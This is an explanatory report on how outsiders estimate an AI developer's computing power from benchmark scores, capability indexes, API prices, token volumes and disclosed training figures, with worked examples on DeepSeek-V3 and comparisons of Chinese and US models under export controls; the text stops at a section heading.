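# Estimating an AI developer's computing power from its models, prices and serving capacity

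## What is being estimated, and what can an outsider observe?

An AI developer's computing power, or "compute", is the amount of arithmetic its chips can do, or have already done, to build and run AI models. It limits how large a model the company can train, how many experiments its researchers can run and how many customers it can serve. Companies rarely publish the figure, so researchers, investors and the officials who write export controls estimate it from what outsiders can observe: a model's test scores, price, speed and usage limits, and how much text it processes.

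OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the only leading developer to have published its capacity over several years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It reported this capacity as electrical power, with 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the resources behind AI, estimated that the 1.9 gigawatts were equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Even with a direct disclosure, the estimate spans nearly a factor of two, because new chips provide far more computing power per gigawatt than old ones and OpenAI has not published its mix.

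### Three different quantities

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used in one model's training run. The fleet is all the AI chips that a company owns or rents on a given date, for any purpose. Serving capacity is the part of the fleet used to answer users, which is called inference.

One company can train a model with more compute than another and still have a smaller fleet and serve fewer users. Suppose company A rents 10,000 chips for 100 days, trains a model, publishes the weights so that anyone can run it, and returns the chips, which leaves it with no fleet and no users to serve. Company B owns 200,000 identical chips, uses 2,000 of them for 100 days to train its own model, and uses most of the rest to serve a hundred million users. A's training run took a million chip-days and B's took 200,000, so if both kept their chips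 equally busy, A trained with five times as much compute.

Real companies show a milder version of this. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending on research and development (R&D) compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those sums with the estimated cost of the final training runs, which produced the companies' released models. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute in a year, of which final runs took 12.3%, or about $27 million. MiniMax spent $141 million, of which final runs took 22.6%, or about $32 million. MiniMax seems to have spent slightly more on final runs despite its smaller total, though the error bars are wide enough that the reverse could be true. Both companies spent most of the money on experiments, synthetic data and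 unreleased models.

Final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute was split about equally between R&D and inference. If both proportions held in the same year, final training runs would use about a twentieth of the company's compute, and an outsider who counted only those runs would underestimate the total by a factor of about twenty.

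It is also hard to say which chips to count as part of a developer's fleet. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Google owns about five million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI guesses in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that Google DeepMind, the division that builds Google's leading models, uses slightly under half of those running. The rest serve cloud customers and systems such as recommendation engines. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI does not control, and counting them might add a quarter to OpenAI's total. The problem is worse for a developer that publishes its weights, because any cloud company can then serve the model, and an outsider can learn nothing about the developer's own chips from the tokens that company processes.

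### How a model uses chips

Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and companies charge by the token. A model consists of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. There are often hundreds of billions of them. To process one token, a chip performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or about 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter. Training takes about three times as much computation per token because the computer must also work backward through the model to correct the weights.

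Many recent models are mixtures of experts. The developer divides much of the model into separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the manual for its database of AI models, specifies that only the parameters in use, called active parameters, count when calculating compute. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, needs about 80 billion FLOP per token. A model that used all trillion would need 2 trillion, 25 times as much. The idle experts still occupy memory. At one byte per parameter, the whole model takes up a thousand gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so the developer needs at least 13 chips just to load it.

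Serving has two stages with different hardware bottlenecks. In prefill, the model reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the chip can fetch a weight from memory and apply it to thousands of tokens together, and its arithmetic speed is the limit. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before. For each token, the chip must fetch all the active weights again, along with the stored record of the conversation, and it does very little arithmetic with them. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, a technical explainer from an investment firm, puts the work at one or two operations per byte fetched when few users share the chip, compared with the two or three hundred operations per byte the chip is designed for. At that rate, more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity is idle while data is fetched from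 memory.

The remedy is batching, in which the chip answers many users at once and applies each fetched weight to all of them. Batching raises throughput, the total tokens per second across all users, but lowers the speed each user sees. Benchmarks of serving hardware therefore report both tokens per second per chip and tokens per second per user, as Tom's Hardware explained in its coverage of one benchmark, InferenceMax. An outsider who times a model's replies measures only the speed per user, which the company can change by adjusting its batch size, without buying more chips.

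Caching complicates token counts in a similar way. A server can keep the intermediate results a model produces while processing a token. If the next request begins with the same text, the server reuses them, and those input tokens, called cache hits, need little new compute. This matters most for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and resend the whole growing record at each one. In *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan, Ibarra and others, 2026), a test of chips on agentic coding, more than 95% of input tokens were cache hits. At 95%, a server has to process only 5,000 tokens of a 100,000-token input from scratch. One company could therefore need many times as many chips as another that reports the same number of tokens a day.

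### Why one H100-equivalent is not always worth another

Fleets mix chips of several makes and ages, so estimators express their size as a number of Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The usual method divides a chip's peak operations per second on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. On this scale, Amazon's Trainium2 equals about two thirds of an H100, according to the Epoch AI researchers You, Somala and Edelman (2025) in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*. The inputs are sometimes uncertain. For example, the researchers found published 16-bit ratings for Huawei's Ascend 910B ranging from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second.

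Peak arithmetic speed is a fair but imperfect guide to training, which processes enormous batches and so keeps the arithmetic units busy. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, has the same peak speed and counts as one full H100-equivalent, but its links to other chips are slower. Epoch AI takes 30–50% of peak as the typical utilization in large training runs, but Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% for the H800.

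The H100-equivalent scale can be badly wrong for decode, because memory limits decode speed. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with about 15% of the H100's arithmetic and unusually fast memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s, equal to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk also judges the H20 arguably better than the H100 at serving users. If that is right, the same chips are equivalent to 224,000 H100s for training and 1.5 million or more for serving, a nearly sevenfold difference due entirely to the choice of unit.

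The gap also changes over time. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) built an Epoch AI index that covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li then combined the index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the capacity to serve agents had grown 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A figure for how many tokens an average H100-equivalent can serve would therefore be too low by a factor of about 1.8 if reused a year later. An estimate of serving capacity needs its own conversion rate, specific to the chips and the kind of traffic.

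### What each signal bears on

Each visible signal is tied mainly to one of the three quantities, and other things besides compute move it.

| Signal | Quantity it bears on | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Training compute of one model | Better algorithms and data; training on another model's outputs |
| Published weights | Training compute, if the number of training tokens is known; compute needed to serve a token | Repeated or discarded training runs, which leave no trace in the weights |
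| API prices (charges for access by software) | Compute needed to serve a token | Profit margin, subsidy, cost of chips and power |
| Output speed | Compute and memory behind each reply | Batch size, active parameters, type of chip |
| Token volumes | Serving capacity | Cache hits, model size, other companies that host the model |
| Rate limits and outages | Serving capacity relative to demand | Sudden growth in use, commercial policy, software faults |

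The middle column has no entry for the fleet as a whole. An outsider can estimate its size only by starting from a training run or from serving capacity and assuming what share of all the chips that represents. An outsider also can't infer the fleet's size from price alone, because price concerns the cost of one token, and a company with a thousand chips can charge the same as a company with a million.

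### One equation, several unknowns

All these inferences share a general form:

observed signal = compute × efficiency × a choice made by the developer

Efficiency covers everything that lets the same chips do more, from better training methods to better serving software. The company's choice may be a profit margin, a batch size or the share of its fleet that serves users. A term can also enter as a divisor, as when better serving software lowers the cost of each token while raising the number of tokens a fleet can handle.

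Token volume is the simplest example. Let *T* be the tokens a company processes in a day, *C* its fleet in H100-equivalents, *r* the tokens that one H100-equivalent can process in a day and *s* the share of the fleet that serves users. Then *T* = *C* × *r* × *s*, so *C* = *T* / (*r* × *s*). Suppose the company announces that it processes 10 trillion tokens a day. An analyst who assumes 100 million tokens a day per H100-equivalent, with 50% of the fleet serving users, estimates a fleet of 200,000 H100-equivalents. Another analyst, who assumes 500 million tokens and 80% of the fleet, estimates 25,000. Both estimates are consistent with the announcement.

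One equation with three unknowns has no single solution, so every method must assume values for two of them. To estimate training compute from a benchmark score, Epoch AI fits curves to models whose compute is known and uses them to infer the unknown model's compute. This assumes that its developer was about as efficient as the others. Estimating from a price requires assuming a margin, and estimating from token volume requires assuming both *r* and *s*.

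Errors in these assumptions multiply. If efficiency is uncertain by a factor of three in either direction and the developer's choice by a factor of two, the answer can be off by a factor of six. Independent errors partly cancel, and combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a typical range of a factor of about 3.7. Bands of this size are normal in the field. Epoch AI grades the estimates in its database as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way, each as a 90% interval, and cites its figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, as an example of the widest band.

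### Why the question is pressed for Chinese developers

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with chips that stayed just within the rules, and the US government then tightened the rules, stopping sales of the H800 in October 2023 and the H20 in April 2025. Whether the controls work depends partly on how much compute Chinese developers have despite them, and few of these developers publish their holdings. Epoch AI's explorer of chip users covers five developers, all American. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed what they spent on compute, but converting that spending into a number of chips requires assumptions about rental prices.

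Sales records don't show how much computing power a developer has, since it may use smuggled chips or rent chips in another country. ChinaTalk estimated the compute available to all of China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. More than a third of the central estimate is chips abroad that Chinese companies use through the cloud, and ChinaTalk is least confident in this part. A national total sets an upper limit on any one company's compute but is otherwise of little help in estimating it.

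Outsiders are left with the models, the prices and the service itself as evidence. Factors other than compute also affect these, and they are especially hard to estimate for Chinese developers. If a Chinese developer releases a model that scores close to the leading American models at a fraction of the price, the score and price are equally consistent with a large undisclosed fleet of chips and with a small fleet at a company that has better algorithms, trained on a rival's outputs or sells below cost.

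## How much training compute does a benchmark score imply?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. If methods stay the same, a model trained with more compute scores higher, so a score can be evidence of how much compute a developer used when it has not disclosed the amount.

### From compute to score

The link has two steps. Most training is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its average error at this task is called the loss. Loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters (*N*) and the number of training tokens (*D*) increase, and a common formula for it is

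*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

where *E* is the error that no amount of training removes and experiments supply the other constants. Training compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*. For any compute budget, some split between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss.

The second step, from loss to score, follows an S-curve. Weak models score near zero or near chance, then scores climb steeply as models improve and level off near 100%. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), an Epoch AI study, fitted such curves to 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude in compute. The researchers tested the fits by predicting the larger models' scores using only the smaller ones. Across a tenfold increase in compute, the predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points on two broad collections of tasks. Individual tasks were much harder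 to predict, so estimators prefer to combine many.

The study converted each model's loss into the training compute needed to reach it with the best split between parameters and tokens. Developers often deliberately train a small model on far more text than that split calls for, because a small model is cheaper to serve. Such a model scores lower than its training compute would allow, so a compute estimate based on its score will tend to be too low.

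### Running the curve backward

Epoch AI used the inverted curve when it searched for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold in the European Union's AI Act. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-curve to models with known compute, then read off the compute that matched the score of the model whose compute was unknown. It took the median of these estimates across benchmarks.

The choice of models for the curve strongly affects the estimate. Epoch AI kept only those at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because older, less efficient models would have made every recent score appear to require more compute than it did. It also advises combining the result with other information about the developer's chips.

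To measure the error, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data, refitted the curves and estimated the missing values:

| Model left out | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
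| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimates were too high for all three Chinese models (DeepSeek-V2 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models). Three cases can't establish a bias, but the largest overestimate, for DeepSeek-V2, suggests one. That model is a mixture of experts with only 21 billion active parameters, and its efficient design probably gave it a higher score than is typical for its training compute.

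The test is also easier than real use, because the missing models came from the same period as the ones on the curve. Epoch AI declined to apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because it was newer than the models on the curve, and progress in algorithms would have made the estimate too high.

There are few independent checks on estimates for closed models. Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At 40% utilization and an assumed $2 per H100-hour, that much compute would cost about $50 million, which is consistent with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's statement that training cost "a few $10M's". The same method gave 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GLM-4-Plus, a closed model from Z.ai. When Z.ai later published the weights of GLM-4.5, Epoch AI estimated that model's training compute at 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighth as much.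 Z.ai may have cut its training compute by that much, but it seems at least as likely that the estimate for GLM-4-Plus was too high.

### A worked example

GPQA Diamond is a set of hard science questions with four answer options each, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. As Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found, accuracy on it rises by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. For two models whose scores differ by Δ points, the implied ratio of compute is

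ratio = 10^(Δ/12)

One point corresponds to 21% more compute. If a model scores 10 points above the trend for some reason other than compute, the estimate is too high by a factor of 10^(10/12), or about 7.

Errors of this size occur in practice. In Epoch AI's results, Llama 3.1-405B scored 51% with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. DeepSeek-V2 scored 9 points lower, at 42%, which implies 5.6 times less compute, or 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The actual figure was about 1.0 × 10²⁴, so the estimate is nearly seven times too high. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33%, which implies 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Epoch AI's estimate from hardware and training time is about 17 times higher, at 2.1 × 10²⁵. Llama 3.1-405B, the reference model for both comparisons, dates from July 2024, and GPT-4 is more than a year older. A median over many benchmarks is more accurate than this single comparison, but it doesn't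 remove the effect of the models' difference in age.

Some of the error is noise. Epoch AI gives an uncertainty of about 3 points for Llama 3.1-405B's score, which corresponds to a factor of 1.8 in compute. Epoch AI lists identical training compute for Meta's Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-70B, but they scored 38% and 45%, which would imply that the second had almost four times the compute of the first.

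A benchmark whose scores rise faster with training compute gives a better estimate only if its scores stay close to the trend. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, Denain found a gain of about 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, so a score 10 points off the trend distorts the estimate by a factor of 3.9 instead of 6.8. But MATH Level 5 scores scatter much more widely around the trend, which cancels some or all of the advantage.

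### Where the curve is flat

The 12-point slope applies only to the middle of the S-curve. Suppose a four-option test follows

score = 25% + 75% × σ(0.64 × (*x* − *x*₀))

where *x* is the base-10 logarithm of compute, *x*₀ marks the middle of the curve, and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) is the standard S-shaped function. The constant 0.64 gives a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase at the midpoint, where the score is 62.5%. There, a score that is 3 points too high raises the estimated compute by a factor of 1.8. For a model whose true score is 95%, the same 3 points raise the estimate by a factor of about 31. Real tests can be worse, because wrong answer keys and badly written questions may put the true ceiling below 100%.

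Scores also stop tracking compute at the floor. Llama 2-70B, trained with 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, scored exactly 25% on GPQA Diamond, and a model with a hundredth of the compute could have scored the same by guessing. Mistral 7B scored 14%, well below chance. Denain attributes such results to models failing to follow the question format, and those scores are useless for estimating compute.

*A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a thousand questions of similar difficulty distinguish sharply between models near that level but hardly at all between others. A test's designer can widen the useful range by spreading the questions over many levels of difficulty, but this leaves few at each level, so the results become noisier.

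### Joining many tests into one scale

Developers also test their models on different benchmarks, and most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models reach the ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed both problems by placing models and tests on a common scale. Their equation is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_*b* × (*C*_*m* − *D*_*b*))

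Here *C*_*m* is the capability of model *m*, *D*_*b* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and the slope α_*b* describes how sharply scores on it rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the observed scores, in this case 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never scored on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were scored on both of their benchmarks. Because the equation uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, the researchers fixed the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one.

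Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs at least four benchmark results to be included. Combining easy and hard tests largely fixes the floor and ceiling problems, because easy tests separate weak models and hard tests separate strong ones. It also reduces the effect of a lucky result on any one test.

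The index itself contains no information about compute. To get from capability to compute, Ho and colleagues used a second equation:

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

*F* is training compute in FLOP, *k* is the gain from more compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. (This *b* is unrelated to the benchmark label above.) They estimated *k* within three generations of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, and got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, for an average of 0.168. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 0.39 units on the paper's scale. GPT-5 is 0.84 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that scale and 20 points above it on the ECI, so a tenfold increase adds roughly 9 ECI points, or 7 to 11 using the lowest and highest values of *k*. This conversion is approximate because Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive.

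The term *b* is difficult to estimate. GPT-5 scores 1.05 units above the original GPT-4. If only compute had changed, OpenAI would have needed about 520 times as much. Epoch AI's estimates of the two models' training compute differ by a factor of three, although it grades its GPT-5 estimate as speculative. The rest of the gain came from better algorithms and data, including the reasoning methods discussed below. Anyone who assumed the same *b* for both models would get the compute wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, and a more precise capability score would not correct the error.

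A single capability score also doesn't show specialization. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability predicted, and several Claude models did worse on a test with images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. An estimate of Anthropic's compute from coding tests alone would be too high. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single capability with four, but each would need its own relation to compute.

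### Where Chinese and US models stand

In Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7. The highest-scoring Chinese model was Kimi K3, from the start-up Moonshot, at 157.3. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.4, the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro 155.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 152.0. Kimi K3's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and that range alone corresponds to a factor of about 3.6 in compute.

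Developers in both countries have since released stronger models. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Points on that index don't convert into ECI points.

Analysts often express the gap as a delay. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Kimi K3 came out a little over four months after the first US model to exceed its score. Epoch AI also found an average delay of four months between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones in early 2026.

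It is tempting to convert the gap into compute. Kimi K3 is 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5, and at 9 points per tenfold increase, Moonshot would have used a little over a quarter of Anthropic's compute. That calculation assumes that both companies get the same capability from the same compute. Past models show how badly this assumption can fail:

| Model | Released | ECI | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
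|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 129.0 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | April 2025 | 139.1 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 146.9 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
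| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |

Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1 have nearly the same score, but xAI used almost 90 times as much compute. An outsider who estimated DeepSeek's training compute from Grok 3's would therefore have overestimated it by a factor of almost 90. The table also shows that a rising score can be a poor guide to growth in a single developer's compute. DeepSeek gained almost 7 points from R1 to V3.2 in under a year, which would imply a fivefold increase in compute, but its estimated compute rose by 5%.

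The developers of the Chinese models in the table published the weights, so there is no need to infer compute from scores. The method matters for closed models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025 with an ECI of 143.8. The most sensible comparison is with Chinese models released around the same time. Based on Z.ai's GLM-4.6 (141.3 points, 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP), Qwen3-Max would have taken about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and based on DeepSeek-V3.2, about 2 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI lists 1.5 × 10²⁵ and grades it as speculative. The ECI score is also very uncertain, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8 that spans a factor of about 80 in compute.

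### Reasoning training and long answers

The contrast between Grok 3 and R1 comes partly from a change in how developers train and run models. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. Its developer pre-trains it in the usual way, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first such models in September 2024.

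DeepSeek's models allow a fairly clean measurement of the effect of extra training, because the company built R1 on top of V3. That training raised estimated compute by about 18% and the ECI by 6.6 points. On the pre-training trend, a 6.6-point gain would require about five times as much compute.

The length of a model's answers also affects its score. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly. The reasoning version has an ECI of 144.8 and the direct version 139.0. An outsider relying on the index would conclude that the reasoning version used more than four times as much training compute, though both have the same number of parameters. Some of the difference in scores probably comes from their separate final training, and some from the extra tokens the reasoning version generates at test time.

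Those extra tokens also take compute, but the developer uses it to serve the model rather than to train it. Epoch AI tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning, which is 128 times the length of a 500-token answer. A high score obtained this way partly reflects how much the tester was willing to spend on each question.

Reasoning also changed the overall trend. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration somewhat earlier, to April 2024. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 9 points, a rise of 14 points a year would mean that leading developers multiplied their training compute by 36 every year, but OpenAI's total capacity, measured in electrical power, only about tripled in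 2025.

Epoch AI declined to estimate the compute of reasoning models from their scores. For OpenAI's o1, it relied on OpenAI's resources and the fact that o1 was probably based on GPT-4o, and it gave no number. Its analysis of the ECI trend treats every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model. Epoch AI would therefore not apply its own method, which has an average error of 2.2, to any current leading model. Calibrating the method for reasoning models would require such models with known compute and comparable limits on answer length.

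### Tuning to public tests

Developers know which benchmarks their customers and rivals watch. They can train on problems that resemble the test, choose the model version that scores best, or let published questions get into the training data. Each raises the score more than the model's capability, so inferring training compute from the score overestimates how much the developer used.

Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune to benchmarks more aggressively, so the ECI may understate how far those models are behind. Most leading Chinese models have open weights. Epoch AI counters selective reporting by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but neither undoes tuning done during training.

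The choice of benchmarks alone can change how models compare. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). The ECI, however, puts Kimi K3 level with Opus 4.8 and almost 4 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* argues that the model does better on benchmarks than in practical use.

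Tests that a developer could not prepare for are a better check. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 70 evaluations of specific hacking and cyber-defense skills on two Chinese models (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 4.3 months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were about eight and five months older. AISI found a somewhat larger gap on long, multi-step tasks in a simulated network.

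These results give little support to the idea that tuning greatly inflates the two models' public scores. The April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro has an ECI of 149.2, within a point of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so its standing in AISI's tests matches its standing on the index. GLM-5.2 did better in AISI's tests than its ECI suggests, since Opus 4.6 is 3 points above it on the index. However, cyber skills are a narrow field, and a model can be strong in them without being strong in general.

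A newer test of professional work, *DAYJOB*, gives a harsher result. It was made by Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers. It tests models on preparing tax work and passes an attempt only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 1.2%, and Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max passed none. Tuning is one possible explanation, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed only 4.8% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.8%. The pass mark is so strict that most models are on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where large and small differences in capability look alike.

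Tuning probably distorts compute estimates less than differences in efficiency do. If tuning had added 3 points to Kimi K3's index value, an estimate of Moonshot's training compute would be about double the true figure. The difference in efficiency between Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1 was more than 40 times larger than that.

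## How many chips does one training run imply?

DeepSeek published its model's active parameter count and number of training tokens, which largely determine training compute. With those two numbers, outsiders can usually calculate the compute of the main training run to within a few tens of percent, so they had no need to infer it from benchmark scores. Converting that compute into a number of chips takes further assumptions, as does estimating the developer's whole fleet from those chips.

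### Counting the arithmetic

The usual formula is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Text that the developer trains on twice counts twice.

The 6 is the sum of the 2 FLOP per parameter needed to process a token and the 4 needed to work backward from the error, layer by layer. In each layer, the computer uses 2 FLOP per parameter to calculate how to change the weights and 2 more to calculate how much the layer's inputs contributed to the error. It needs the second result to correct the previous layer.

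The formula counts only arithmetic that involves a weight. It leaves out the part of attention in which the model compares each token with earlier ones, and this work grows with the length of the text. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives DeepSeek's own count for texts of 4,096 tokens. By that count, training DeepSeek-V3 took about 250 billion FLOP per token, 13% more than the 222 billion that the formula gives. The count was 23% above the formula for DeepSeek-V2, less than 1% above it for Llama 3.1-405B, and 9% below it for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. At that length, the formula is accurate enough for any purpose here.

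The formula fails for very long texts. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only 27% as much compute per token as DeepSeek-V3.2, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), because DeepSeek redesigned the attention mechanism. The formula implies that V4-Pro needs more, because it has more active parameters. Developers usually keep very long texts to a small part of training, which limits the error.

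Post-training, the work that turns a pre-trained model into a finished product, is a more serious omission from a count of pre-training tokens. It took only 0.2% of the reported chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, but newer models get far more. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* recounts that Moonshot trained nine separate teacher models by reinforcement learning and then distilled them into one to make Kimi K3. Moonshot also created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual machines for training and testing the model.

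Reinforcement learning also uses chips inefficiently, because the model spends most of the time generating answers. Denain and Wu assumed that it runs at 5–20% of peak speed, and at 1–10% in their appendix. If it adds 20% to a model's FLOP and runs at 10% of peak speed, while pre-training runs at 30%, it adds 60% to the chip-hours.

### DeepSeek-V3, where the answer is known

DeepSeek-V3 is the best test case because its developer published the chip-hours as well. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives

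6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and DeepSeek's own count per token gives 3.7 × 10²⁴.

The run used 2,048 H800 chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on that cluster. Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million.

These figures make it possible to calculate utilization:

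utilization = FLOP ÷ (chip-seconds × peak speed)

An H800 can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, 2.664 million chip-hours would produce 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek needed 3.3 × 10²⁴, so its utilization was about 35%. The chips lost the rest of their capacity waiting for memory, other chips and the slowest part of the cluster.

That result is believable, at the top of the 15–35% range that Denain and Wu assumed for the H800. If DeepSeek had reported a tenth as many hours, the implied utilization would have been 350%, which is impossible. However, the check relies on DeepSeek's own figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens, because anyone can count the parameters in published weights but not the tokens used to train them.

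A utilization figure also means little without the peak it refers to. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles faster. Against the 8-bit peak that Denain and Wu used, 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the run's utilization was 23%. An estimator can use either figure with its own peak, but pairing the 35% with the 8-bit peak would understate the number of chips by a third.

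### LongCat 2.0 and Kimi K3

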